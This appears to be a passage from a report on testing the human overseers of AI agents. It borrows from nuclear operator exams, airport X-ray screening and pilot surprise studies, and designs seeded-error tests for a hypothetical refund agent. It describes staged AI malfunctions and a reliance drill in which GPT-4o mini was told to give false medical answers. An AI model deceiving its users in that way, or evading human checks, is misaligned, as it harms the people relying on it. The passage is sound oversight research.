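Several crews may take the same scenario on the same day if the examiners keep them apart, but nobody may reuse it on a later day. Plant companies asked whether they could reuse material if candidates signed a confidentiality agreement. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Program Feedback* rules this out because a ban on reuse is the most effective way to reduce the risk of a leak. Instructors who know the examination's contents may not give candidates technical coaching. Before each run, the simulator operator resets the digital recorders so that the crew can't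 read what happened to the previous one.

These precautions prevent candidates from anticipating a particular fault, but, as in any announced drill, they still expect one.

### When the automatic function fails

The part of the examination closest to AI oversight is manual control of a failed automatic function. The NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Training on Changes* (2021), a set of slides for examiners, defines this as a case where equipment will not respond to plant conditions unless an operator intervenes. One of its examples is a reactor that has failed to shut itself down.

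A protection system normally shuts a reactor down, or trips it, when a measurement such as pressure passes a set limit. For the test, the simulator operator disables the automatic trip, so the reactor keeps running after the measurement passes the limit. The candidate has to notice that the reactor has not tripped, shut it down by hand, and check that the power is falling. If the manual trip also fails, the crew needs another method. Some reactors have a standby system that injects a liquid to absorb neutrons, and the NRC lists starting it as an example of a simple critical task.

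New reactor operators and candidates going straight for a senior licence must each face at least one failed automatic function. A candidate going straight for a senior licence must be at the controls when it fails. Operators who already hold a licence and are moving up to a senior one are exempt. The failed function could be a reactor trip, but a standby pump that doesn't start by itself would also count.

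The slides also list actions that don't count. Confirming that an automatic trip worked doesn't count, because the operator has only watched. Neither does starting a pump that never had an automatic start, because no automatic function has failed. Telephoning a colleague to operate the equipment doesn't count either, because the examiner can't tell whether the candidate can operate it.

Companies that rely on automatic limits for their AI systems could apply the same distinction. An overseer who has seen an automatic halt work a dozen times has practised monitoring but has never had to stop the system. The test should therefore include a run in which the halt doesn't happen.

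### What the regulator's audit found

Experienced examiners still make mistakes in choosing critical tasks. The NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024) audited 14 operating tests from 2022 and 2023 and checked every critical task against the rules. It concluded that the method was adequate and that examiners generally applied it consistently, but it found three kinds of error.

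The first was that the author hadn't marked two tasks as critical, though they met the definition. One was isolating a steam generator with a ruptured tube, which is essential to dealing with that emergency. No candidate performed either task badly, so the omissions didn't affect the results. If someone had, the examiner might have graded it as an ordinary mistake.

Two other critical tasks were impossible to fail. In one case, the boundary was the appearance of instabilities in the reactor's coolant flow, and the auditor doubted that the simulator could produce them. In the other, candidates had to complete the task before finishing a certain step in the emergency procedure, but they couldn't finish that step without completing the task. Passing either task would have looked like evidence of skill.

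The auditors also found arbitrary time limits in three of the 14 tests. Test authors had used alternative boundaries 27 times, and six of these were time limits with no clear basis. In two cases, the only explanation on file was "agreement by management". Four of the six came from a single test written before the NRC issued extra guidance on the subject.

The NRC staff recommended telling test writers explicitly that it must be possible to fail a critical task, and requiring them to record the reason for any time limit. The error rates may not apply elsewhere, because the sample was only fourteen tests and the NRC was auditing its own programme, but other organisations probably make the same kinds of error. A company writing its first test for AI overseers has less experience than the NRC and usually no outside auditor.

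Staff also reviewed the grading of all 75 operating tests given between April 2022 and April 2024. Examiners had recorded only 11 missed critical tasks, even though a test normally includes six to ten such tasks and several candidates take it. The candidates may have been well prepared, since they had finished a long training programme, but easy boundaries would also produce a low number. The total alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

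### Overseers of automated vehicles

Road traffic rules are closer in subject to AI oversight because they cover people who supervise software that makes its own driving decisions, but they require much less proof of skill.

California's 2018 regulations cover test drivers, who sit in the vehicle and take over when necessary, and remote operators, who monitor a driverless vehicle from elsewhere. A test driver needs three years of licensed driving and an acceptable driving record, and must complete the manufacturer's training programme, which includes time behind the wheel with the automated system and practice in recovering from hazardous situations. The manufacturer certifies that remote operators have enough training to do the job safely. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed a revision in April 2025, so a company that wants to copy these details should check the version in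 force.

A Californian test driver has shown the state, through the licence test, that they can drive an ordinary car. The manufacturer attests to their ability to supervise the automated system. The department receives an outline of the course, but no state examiner watches the candidate take over from a failing vehicle.

Germany created the role of technical supervisor in 2021, for vehicles that drive themselves within approved areas. The supervisor must be able to stop the vehicle by deactivating it, and can also intervene when it can't continue on its own by approving a manoeuvre that it proposes. A 2022 ordinance sets the qualifications, which are broadly a technical degree or diploma, a driving licence and training on the vehicle. These show that the supervisor has relevant knowledge, but a degree in mechanical engineering is weak evidence that someone will deactivate the right vehicle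 in time.

Manufacturers may well run demanding practical tests of their own, but neither set of rules prescribes the kind of independent examination, with set failures and boundaries, that the NRC requires. A certificate from one manufacturer may therefore be much stronger evidence of competence than a certificate from another.

### A test for the refund agent

The nuclear method can be applied to the refund agent on a smaller scale. Suppose the retailer has adopted two of the safeguards suggested earlier. It holds every approved refund for 30 minutes before paying it, and the agent is supposed to halt automatically if it approves more than 10 refunds a minute. Normal demand is about one a minute. The retailer could then use five scenarios:

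| Scenario | Starting conditions | Required action | Boundary | Evidence recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Normal queue, with one approved refund for a coat that never came back | Reverse that refund and leave the others alone | Before its 30-minute hold ends | Time of the reversal, and whether valid refunds were paid |
| Intervene | The agent begins approving refunds for goods that never reached the warehouse | Block refunds without a warehouse receipt, hold those already approved, and keep the agent running | Before the first bad refund is paid | Settings changed, bad refunds paid, and valid requests handled |
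| Stop after the automatic halt fails | The agent approves 40 unjustified refunds a minute and keeps running | Halt the agent, hold the queue, and list the payments sent, held and pending | Before unjustified payments reach €10,000 | Time of each action, payment records, and the candidate's list |
| Stop after the first control fails | As above, but the stop button has no effect | Notice that approvals are continuing, halt the agent another way, then hold and list the payments | As above | Time between the failed attempt and the successful one |
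| False alarm | A product recall causes a burst of valid refunds, at 8 a minute | Check the records and let the agent continue | No unnecessary halt or block before the scenario ends | Records opened, actions taken, and the candidate's explanation |

The time limit for the third scenario comes from the retailer's loss limit. The retailer pays the first bad refund 30 minutes after the agent approves it, and at this rate losses reach the limit five minutes later, so the candidate has 35 minutes from the first bad approval. A manager who chose a five-minute limit because it sounds more demanding would repeat the error the NRC's auditors found. If the retailer has a real reason to want a faster response, such as the number of customers affected, it should calculate the limit from that.

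Even with the long time limit, a candidate can fail by halting the agent and doing nothing more. An agent halted after 10 minutes has already approved €20,000 in bad refunds, and all of them will be paid unless the candidate also holds the queue. An examiner who stopped the clock when the agent halted would pass someone who went on to lose twice the permitted amount.

Including a false alarm departs from the nuclear model. The NRC discourages events that require no action, because they reveal little about the candidate, although it does penalise candidates who cause an avoidable shutdown. For the refund overseer, leaving the agent alone is often the right decision, and a test with a fault in every scenario would teach candidates to stop the agent whenever they felt unsure. Because a candidate could also pass the false alarm by doing nothing, the examiner should check that the candidate opened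 the recall notice and the order records, and should ask afterwards why they let the agent continue.

Before the first examination, a colleague who won't be taking the test should run each of the four fault scenarios twice, once responding correctly to check that the task can be passed, and once doing nothing to check that it can be failed. If the bad refunds never reach the boundary in the second run, nobody can fail the task. This check would probably have caught both impossible-to-fail tasks in the NRC's audit.

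During the test, the candidate works alone with the same screen and login rights as at work. The examiner plays the warehouse staff and the manager, answers only what the candidate asks, and takes as long to answer as those people normally would. Each candidate gets a different mix of products, customers and starting times, and the fault shouldn't always begin at the same point. Candidates who take the same version do so on the same day and don't meet between sessions.

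The examiner keeps the agent's log, the payment records and a screen recording, all timestamped from the same clock, until any appeal is over. Without a common clock, the examiner may be unable to tell whether the candidate reversed a refund before or after it was paid. The scenarios also depend on the candidate noticing the fault, and measuring that skill properly takes many more seeded errors than the handful in this test.

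Writing such a test takes work. The NRC found that 79% of the examinations developed under the new standards took its staff fewer than 283 hours each. A test for one refund agent would be much smaller, but the retailer would need to write new versions for each group of candidates.

### Why an AI system is harder to simulate

Plant simulators can rely on physics, so engineers can calculate how quickly the temperature will rise if a pump stops, and the same fault from the same starting point produces nearly the same result each time. To protect this, the NRC forbids exam authors to change the simulator's model of the plant to get the effect they want. Engineers have no comparable equations for predicting how an AI agent will behave when it goes wrong.

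An agent based on a language model can respond differently to the same message on different days. If the retailer uses the live agent in its test, one candidate may face a clear malfunction and the next a mild one, or none at all if the agent handles a misleading customer message correctly. A recording of an earlier malfunction would give every candidate the same fault, but it can't show what the agent would have done after a candidate intervened, for example by blocking one class of refunds.

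A compromise is to let the real agent handle ordinary requests and have the examiner insert the faults, much as the operator of a nuclear simulator inserts a failed pump. Software between the agent and the payment queue could add unjustified approvals at a set rate, stop adding them when the candidate applies the right block, and disable the stop button when the scenario requires it. This makes the test fairer, but it covers only faults that somebody has already imagined. Plant engineers face this problem too, though they can draw on decades of incident reports and detailed studies of how a reactor can fail.

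Surprises during the test are also harder to interpret when the system is an AI agent. The NRC stops a scenario if the simulator does something unplanned and unexplained that diverts the candidates, but an AI agent's unplanned behaviour may be what the overseer will have to deal with at work. The examiner could let the scenario continue and later use the recording to decide whether the candidate responded reasonably, but shouldn't fail someone for missing a boundary that the surprise made unreachable.

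Finally, the agent may change after the retailer has checked the test. The NRC allows only editorial changes to a job performance measure once examiners have validated it, and plant companies give the examiners a list of significant differences between the simulator and the real plant. The retailer should likewise record the model version, its instructions, the tools it can use and its payment limits, and list every difference between the test system and the live one. If the supplier updates the model the week before the examination, someone has to run the scenarios again, because the new version might fail more quickly or describe its decisions differently on the screen. The old time limits and cues would then no longer fit the job.

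## Testing whether the overseer notices the error

If an examiner says "Stop the agent now" and the candidate halts it within ten seconds, the examiner learns that the candidate can find and work the control. But the examiner detected the problem and decided what to do. The Uber operator in Tempe, who wasn't watching the road, might well have passed a test like this.

To test the earlier steps, the examiner needs errors that the candidate has to find unaided. A seeded error is a known wrong output placed among real or realistic ones. For example, a queue of valid refunds might include an approved refund for a coat that never reached the warehouse. Because the examiner knows which outputs are wrong, they can calculate the share that the candidate catches. They can't do this with errors that the agent makes by itself, because nobody knows how many of those the candidate missed.

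### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest description of how to seed errors in AI output. The paper defines people as over-reliant if they try to act on an AI system's advice when they would have found a better answer without it. A reliance drill deliberately makes a working AI system worse to test whether its user over-relies on it.

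The investigator begins by deciding how to impair the AI. The mistake shouldn't be obvious, but it has to be bad enough that the user would have done better alone. If that point is unknown, the investigator can use mistakes of varying severity and treat a missed glaring one as stronger evidence than a missed subtle one. The investigator can edit the outputs by hand or instruct a language model to mislead. Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to give a false answer to a medical question, with a short and convincing explanation. The model named the wrong heart condition, although it usually answered correctly without that instruction.

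The next step is a risk assessment. An unannounced drill during normal work is the most realistic kind, but a user who follows the bad advice could hurt someone. Hunter and colleagues advise more caution when people work under time pressure, decisions are open-ended or irreversible, or there are few fail-safes. A manager can time the drill to avoid emergencies, or let some staff suspend it. For nuclear command and control, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

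During the drill, the investigator checks whether the user acts on the bad advice. In one hypothetical example, doctors use an AI system to draft emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a small medical error. The email system blocks sending during the drill. The retailer could similarly mark seeded refunds so that the payment system never pays them, even if the overseer approves them.

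Afterwards, the investigator checks for harm, corrects any, and debriefs the user. Without a debrief, users might reject good advice or switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. Staff who expect to be tricked may also become anxious, so the investigator should monitor morale. A user who fails gets a warning at first, and a course if the problem continues. If many users fail, Hunter and colleagues suggest changing the decision process or, in the extreme case, removing the AI.

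They report no results from a drill, but they outline a trial in which about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions, some without AI, some with it, and some with one or two deliberately wrong suggestions followed by feedback. Until someone runs such a trial, their closest precedent is the fake scam email that many companies send to their own staff.

The drill also doesn't measure everything in its definition. A student who accepts a false diagnosis may trust the AI too much or may not know the right answer. To tell which, the examiner would have to give the student similar cases without AI. An employer shouldn't authorise the student yet in either case, but a student who trusts the AI too much needs practice in checking, while one who doesn't know the answer needs to learn more medicine.

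In another example from Hunter and colleagues, a student passes by reporting every mistake, and an examiner flags anyone who misses one. This amounts to a perfect-score requirement, but a student who reports every diagnosis as wrong also passes. Hunter and colleagues recognise that rejecting good advice is a serious problem too, but leave a test for it to future work.

### Experiments with bad AI advice

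Although reliance drills are untested, researchers have given professionals bad AI advice in experiments. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists each assessed 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for fictional patients were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation. A seeded error should therefore include the explanation the AI would normally provide, since a wrong answer without one may be easier to reject.

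In a larger 2025 study of unfair recommendations, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system not designed to do so, and some received none. According to the EDPS, the participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. They may not have noticed the unfairness, or they may have noticed and not cared, and each problem would need a different remedy. Bias is hard to see in a single decision, so an overseer who reviews one applicant at a time may need figures for the whole group.

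An AI agent's own account of its work can distract the person overseeing it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. This research is evidence about habits and gives no detection rate, but it suggests which errors to seed. For the refund agent, the examiner could include an approval whose note says that the warehouse confirmed the return, when the warehouse record shows nothing. The candidate would have to check the record to catch the error.

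### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

Airports have much more experience with seeded errors. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the security screener reports it. The screener then gets immediate feedback. By 2005, researchers were using these records to assess individual screeners.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must take extra training and pass an image test before they resume work. At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the fictional threats, compared with about 80% to 90% in earlier studies elsewhere.

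That figure probably overstates how many real threats the screeners would catch. Riz à Porta and colleagues showed 600 of the composite images to 51 screeners, who judged 34% of them unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object or float at an odd angle. Others were in places where no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of the images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with only 8% of the images of bags and suitcases. Screeners who do well on fictional threats also tend to do better in a certification test, so the method is more useful for comparing screeners than for estimating how many bombs they would find.

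Seeded refunds could be recognizable as tests in similar ways. They might have order numbers in an unusual format, or all arrive just after the examiner logs in. The retailer can check by mixing seeded errors with the agent's real past errors and asking experienced staff to tell them apart. If the staff do clearly better than guessing, the seeded errors should be made more realistic.

### Why people miss rare errors

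Most of what an overseer sees is correct, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Training and experience don't remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found it among newly qualified screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found that specialists missed 30% of cancers when the images appeared in their normal clinical work, and 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was much more common (described in HealthManagement.org's *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*).

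The rarity of each kind of error also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game with 78 kinds of illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A refund overseer who is good at spotting missing returns, which turn up every week, might still overlook a duplicate refund that turns up once a year.

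Researchers have several explanations for why people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading account in which people who rarely find anything demand more evidence before reporting a target and give up searching sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributes most of the misses at 10% to wandering attention.

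Feedback may make overseers more likely to miss rare errors. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which rare targets shifted participants towards answering "nothing there" only when they learned after each trial whether they had been right. People who are told hundreds of times that there was nothing to find learn to expect nothing. A refund overseer seldom gets such feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect in this job. But the mammography result comes from specialists doing their normal work, which is a reason not to count on the effect being smaller.

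Seeding errors can also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students did 250 searches for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the searches contained one. Some students also did 50 extra searches, scattered among the others, that always contained a T and ended by showing them where it was. With the extra searches, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary searches, and false alarms remained below 2.2%.

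Two results limit what a company can expect from seeding errors. When the students looked for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra searches. An overseer who sees many seeded refunds for missing coats may therefore get better at spotting only missing coats. The extra searches also raised the share of searches containing a target from 10% to 25%, and Becker and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to targets seeming more common. A retailer whose agent is wrong 1% of the time would need a great many seeded errors to make errors seem that common, and the overseer would probably lose the advantage once the seeding stopped. A detection rate measured during heavy seeding is therefore likely to be higher than the rate in the weeks that follow.

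Other research is less encouraging about using seeded errors to reduce misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce the misses, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, though they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people check each image. A company could reasonably use seeded errors to measure how well its overseers notice errors and still rely on a second reviewer to catch more of the real errors.

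### Hits, false alarms and the response criterion

An examiner learns little from the share of errors a candidate catches without also knowing how many correct outputs the candidate flagged. Signal detection theory considers two rates together. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs the candidate flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs flagged.

In this theory, every output looks more or less suspicious to the overseer. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but there is an overlap, because some errors look normal and some correct outputs look odd. The overseer flags everything above a certain level of suspicion, called the response criterion. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime", measures how far apart the two groups look to the overseer:

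d' = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.10) is −1.282. A common measure of the criterion is c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2, which is zero for an overseer with no bias toward flagging or not flagging, and negative for one who flags readily.

Suppose the refund agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are wrong. An overseer with H = 0.90 and F = 0.10 catches 9 of the 10 errors and also flags 99 of the 990 correct outputs. The overseer's sensitivity is

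d' = 1.282 − (−1.282) = 2.564.

The retailer then asks the overseer to catch 99% of errors. The overseer hasn't become any better at telling good refunds from bad ones, so d' stays the same and only the criterion can move:

z(F) = z(0.99) − d' = 2.326 − 2.564 = −0.238.

That corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 0.41, or roughly 400 correct outputs. The criterion c has fallen from 0 to about −1.04.

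| How the overseer works | H | F | Errors caught, of 10 | Correct outputs flagged, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags clearly suspicious outputs | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 99 |
| Flags anything slightly odd | 0.99 | 0.41 | 9.9 on average | About 400 |
| Flags everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 | 990 |

The stricter policy catches on average one more error in roughly every 1,100 outputs, but it adds about 300 false alarms per 1,000. If a colleague needs two minutes to clear each wrongly flagged refund, the time spent clearing them rises from a little over 3 hours per 1,000 outputs to more than 13.

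Airport screeners show the same trade-off. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) describes a test in which professional screeners first judged bags as they would at work, and in other parts passed a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless. The analysis excluded ten of the 31 screeners, who hardly changed their behaviour. Among the other 21, the hit rate for familiar types of threat rose from 79% to 90%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 25%. Eye tracking found no significant change in how often they looked at the threats, which suggests that they were applying a different standard to what they saw.

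The simple formula underestimates false alarms. Applied to the screeners' average rates, it predicts a false alarm rate of about 19% at a 90% hit rate, but the actual rate was 25%. Sterchi and colleagues suggest that some prohibited items are harder to spot than others, so they vary more in how suspicious they look. The formula assumes that cases with and without a prohibited item vary equally. Their correction gives z(F) a weight of 0.5 or 0.6. If refund errors vary in the same way, reaching a 99% hit rate would produce between about 670 and 780 false alarms in the example, not 400. Nobody has measured the right weight for refunds, and Sterchi and colleagues warn against assuming that theirs applies to every task.

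### Including outputs that should be left alone

An overseer who stops every output catches 100% of the errors, so the test also has to include outputs that the candidate should leave alone. Some should be routine, and others should look suspicious but be valid, such as a refund for a coat that the warehouse logged under an old order number. The five-scenario test for the refund agent includes one suspicious but valid output, but a single case can't establish a candidate's false-alarm rate.

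The examiner should report H and F separately and set a limit for each, because a single "percentage correct" score would be misleading when errors are rare. In the example, an overseer who approves all 1,000 outputs without reading them is right 99% of the time, while the one who catches 9 of the 10 errors is right only 90% of the time. The limit on false alarms should be stricter for halting the agent than for reversing a single refund.

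The share of wrong outputs in the test is harder to choose. If half of them are wrong, candidates will expect errors and probably catch more than they would at work. If only 1% are wrong, as in the example, a test with 20 seeded errors needs 2,000 outputs, which would take more than eight hours at 15 seconds each. At 10%, the test would take 50 minutes, but the result will probably somewhat overstate how many errors the candidate would catch at work.

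To keep the test realistic and its length manageable, the retailer could spread the seeded errors over several weeks in which the candidate works under a qualified colleague. Errors would then stay rare, the candidate wouldn't know when to expect one, and the colleague could catch any real error that the candidate missed. The candidate should know that the retailer seeds errors, but not when. The colleague must not react to a seeded error before the candidate has had a chance to, or the test will measure whether the colleague notices errors rather than whether the candidate does.

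### Override rates and review times

AI systems often log how often each overseer overrides them and how long each review takes. Companies can therefore have data on their overseers without running any test, but these figures are easy to misread.

The overseer who catches 9 errors and raises 99 false alarms overrides 108 outputs in 1,000, or 10.8%. Someone who picked 108 outputs at random would have the same override rate but would catch only about one error. The rate also barely changes with the quality of the AI. If the AI made 2 errors per 1,000 instead of 10, the first overseer's overrides would fall only from 108 to about 102, because nearly all of them were false alarms.

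A very low override rate may mean that the overseer accepts whatever the system produces (automation bias), that the system is rarely wrong, or that the employer doesn't want overrides. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and its advisers had the authority to change the result. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. A low override rate in those offices was better evidence of the managers' pressure than of the advisers' ability to spot a wrong category.

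Review time has a similar weakness, because an experienced overseer may recognise a valid refund in three seconds, while a distracted one may leave a refund open for three minutes while answering email. Longer reviews don't necessarily mean better judgment either. The screeners who applied the stricter standard took about 11 seconds on average to clear a harmless bag, up from about 7. They had become more cautious, but on Sterchi and colleagues' corrected measure they were no better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones.

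Very short review times are more informative, because overseers can't check a document they haven't had time to open. If the warehouse record takes five seconds to load and an overseer approves each refund in two, the overseer isn't consulting it. Even then, the cause may be the workload. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients, many employees processed notices without proper review, and the EDPS attributes this partly to targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

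The retailer can use both figures to decide whose work to check. A sudden fall in one overseer's review times, or an override rate far from that of colleagues with similar queues, is a good reason to check the workload and then seed errors into that person's queue. If the overseer still catches the errors and leaves the valid refunds alone, the unusual figures may just reflect a faster way of working.

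## Whether a pass predicts performance on the job

Candidates in a practical examination know that a fault is coming, though not which one or when, so they arrive rested, put their phones away and watch for it. An overseer at work has no such warning. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from airline pilots, because researchers can test working pilots on both expected and unexpected emergencies.

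### Expected and unexpected emergencies

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly every time to in-flight emergencies presented the way pilots practise them in training. The researchers then presented the same emergencies in situations that training doesn't normally use. The pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

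An examiner who had seen only the first half would have given all 18 pilots a perfect score. They had the skills, but they had practised them in drills where, as Casner puts it, people know "exactly what's coming and when". Geven adds that ordinary drills don't let pilots practise recognising an emergency in its many forms. The summary is evidence that a perfect score in a drill can mislead, but it gives no error rate, so we can't tell how often this happens.

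*An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training* (Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, 2014) reports numbers from a study of 45 airline pilots, all qualified on the Boeing 737. The study mainly compared ways of simulating a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. In a briefing, the pilots heard the recommended recovery procedure, which is to push the nose down until the stall warning stops, and only then level the wings and add thrust as needed.

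The experimenters told the pilots that they would fly a familiarisation approach to an airport in Washington and should expect to break it off near the ground. At 2,100 feet, a 74-knot tailwind built up within five seconds and the aircraft stalled. All 45 agreed afterwards that it had surprised them, and 37 agreed strongly. How well they did depends on what one counts:

| What the pilot did | Pilots, out of 45 |
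|---|---|
| Recovered from the stall | 45 |
| Added thrust at an acceptable point | 34 |
| Made little or no use of the rudder pedals during the warning | 23 |
| Pushed the nose down before trying to level the wings | 20 |
| Held the nose down until the warning stopped | 19 |
| Followed the whole procedure | 10 |

An examiner who looked only at the outcome would pass everyone, while one who required the full procedure would fail 35 of the 45. Neither would be obviously wrong. One pilot started about 1,950 feet above the ground and lost nearly 1,700 feet before recovering. He would have got full marks in a written test on stall recovery, but he kept saying "get the nose down, get the nose down" without doing it, and said afterwards that he couldn't make himself do what he knew he had to.

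The figure of 10 in 45 probably overstates the effect of surprise, because the tailwind was extreme, the scoring was strict, and many of the pilots had spent years learning an older technique that relied on engine power and aimed to lose as little height as possible. They also seem to have faced the surprise before practising the new procedure in the simulator. After practice, the average pilot did well in an announced check, but the improvement could be due to the practice, the announcement or both.

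*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) tested 20 airline pilots on the same stall when they expected it and when they did not. The pilots had a short practice session first, and half of them then met the unexpected stall before the expected one. For the expected stall, they knew that something would make the aircraft stall after about three minutes. For the unexpected one, they believed that the stall exercises were over and that they were now judging how well the simulator reproduced illusions of movement. The stall began while they were looking down at a scale to rate how sick they felt.

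The researchers scored the pilots on four criteria from the stall recovery procedure. When the stall came as a surprise, 14 of the 20 pilots met fewer criteria than when they expected it, and five of those met three fewer. The other six met the same number. All the pilots recovered safely both times, so the surprise mostly affected how closely they followed the procedure. The practice session was too short to make them fully proficient, and the researchers couldn't rule out that thorough training would protect against surprise.

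Their explanation is that people interpret what they see through a mental picture of the situation. A pilot who thinks the task is about illusions has to discard that picture before recalling the stall procedure, which takes time and effort. This kind of surprise differs from startle, the physical reaction to something sudden and intense such as a loud bang. An overseer of the refund agent will rarely be startled but could easily be surprised. After months of normal refunds, the overseer may attribute a burst of odd approvals to a sale or a late warehouse update.

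The figures for pilots don't transfer directly to overseeing AI systems, because the time available to respond differs. A pilot in a stall has seconds, while a refund overseer may have half an hour and so has much more time to reconsider a wrong first impression. Someone overseeing a coding agent that can delete a database in nine seconds has no time to reconsider.

An employer can add some surprise to the examination by copying the false ending. The examiner could say the test is over and give the candidate a feedback form, and the agent could start to malfunction while the candidate fills it in. This would probably stop working once the first group of candidates told later ones about it. An unannounced fault during the weeks of supervised work is harder to predict.

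### Whether varied training helps

Training that varies the faults can narrow the gap between performance in drills and performance on the job. In a simulator experiment, 20 airline pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures in an unfamiliar type of aircraft. Ten practised in the usual way, repeating one kind of failure before moving on to the next, and knew what would happen each time. The other ten faced the failures in mixed order, with changes in timing, wind and affected side. Before each new pair of runs, they were told only that something would fail.

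All 20 then flew a circuit in which one engine gradually lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots from the varied group landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten from the predictable group. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control of the aircraft.

That is a large difference for about half an hour of practice, but the test came immediately afterwards, so it isn't known whether the advantage would have lasted. The varied group also did no better than the other when the airspeed indicator gave false readings, a fault neither group had practised. Practising many versions of a missing warehouse receipt may therefore help an overseer recognise a new version without helping with duplicate refunds.

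The varied group also took longer to identify some of the failures during practice. A training manager who compared the two groups at that stage might have concluded that the predictable course was better.

Designers of such training also have to decide whether trainees should ever let a failure run past the first warning. Some flight instructors worry that this teaches pilots to ignore alarms. In *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, Landman, Mol and colleagues trained 20 pilots by having them fly into a stall, past one or more alarms, before recovering. Another 20 started from a paused simulator with the alarm about to sound and had to respond at once.

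In a later surprise stall, the first group took an average of 2.36 seconds to push the nose down and the second took 2.49, so going past the alarms had not measurably slowed the pilots' reactions. The first group also pushed down less violently and was somewhat better at telling real stalls from false ones, though these differences fell just short of statistical significance. For the refund agent, these results modestly support letting trainees watch a malfunction grow in the training system, from the first odd approval to a runaway queue, as long as they also practise stopping it early.

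Researchers have also tried to teach people to handle surprise, whatever its cause, with mixed results. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a test by a researcher named Gillen in which targeted training helped crews keep control in both a sudden emergency and one that built up slowly. In the sudden emergency, identifying the problem mattered most to a crew's success. But *Training Startle and Surprise Management On The Flight Deck* reports an experiment with 25 airline pilots, about half of whom learned a routine called Aviate, Breathe, Check. The training had no significant effect on their flying, stress or mental effort, though with groups that small, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

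Pilots may not use a method in flight even if it works in the simulator. *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise* mentions simulator trials in which methods for managing startle and surprise improved pilots' decisions, but also anecdotal reports that pilots don't apply them in full during real flights. *Recovery from startle and surprise* surveyed 239 airline pilots who had learned one of these methods for use at work. On the whole, they felt it reduced stress and left them better prepared. One reason they gave for not using it was the urge to act quickly, which is presumably strongest in the emergencies the method is meant for.

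More procedures won't close the gap either. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* that automated aircraft can get into too many states for anyone to write a checklist for each. They expect the remaining emergencies to become rarer and stranger as automation improves. The same is likely to be true of AI agents, because their makers fix the common faults first.

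### Automation bias and complacency

Surprise affects overseers who are paying attention when the fault appears. Many aren't, because a system that is nearly always right gives them little reason to keep checking it. Researchers call this complacency. It is closely related to automation bias, which leads to errors of commission and omission. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation, such as approving a refund because the agent marked it as valid. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system didn't flag it.

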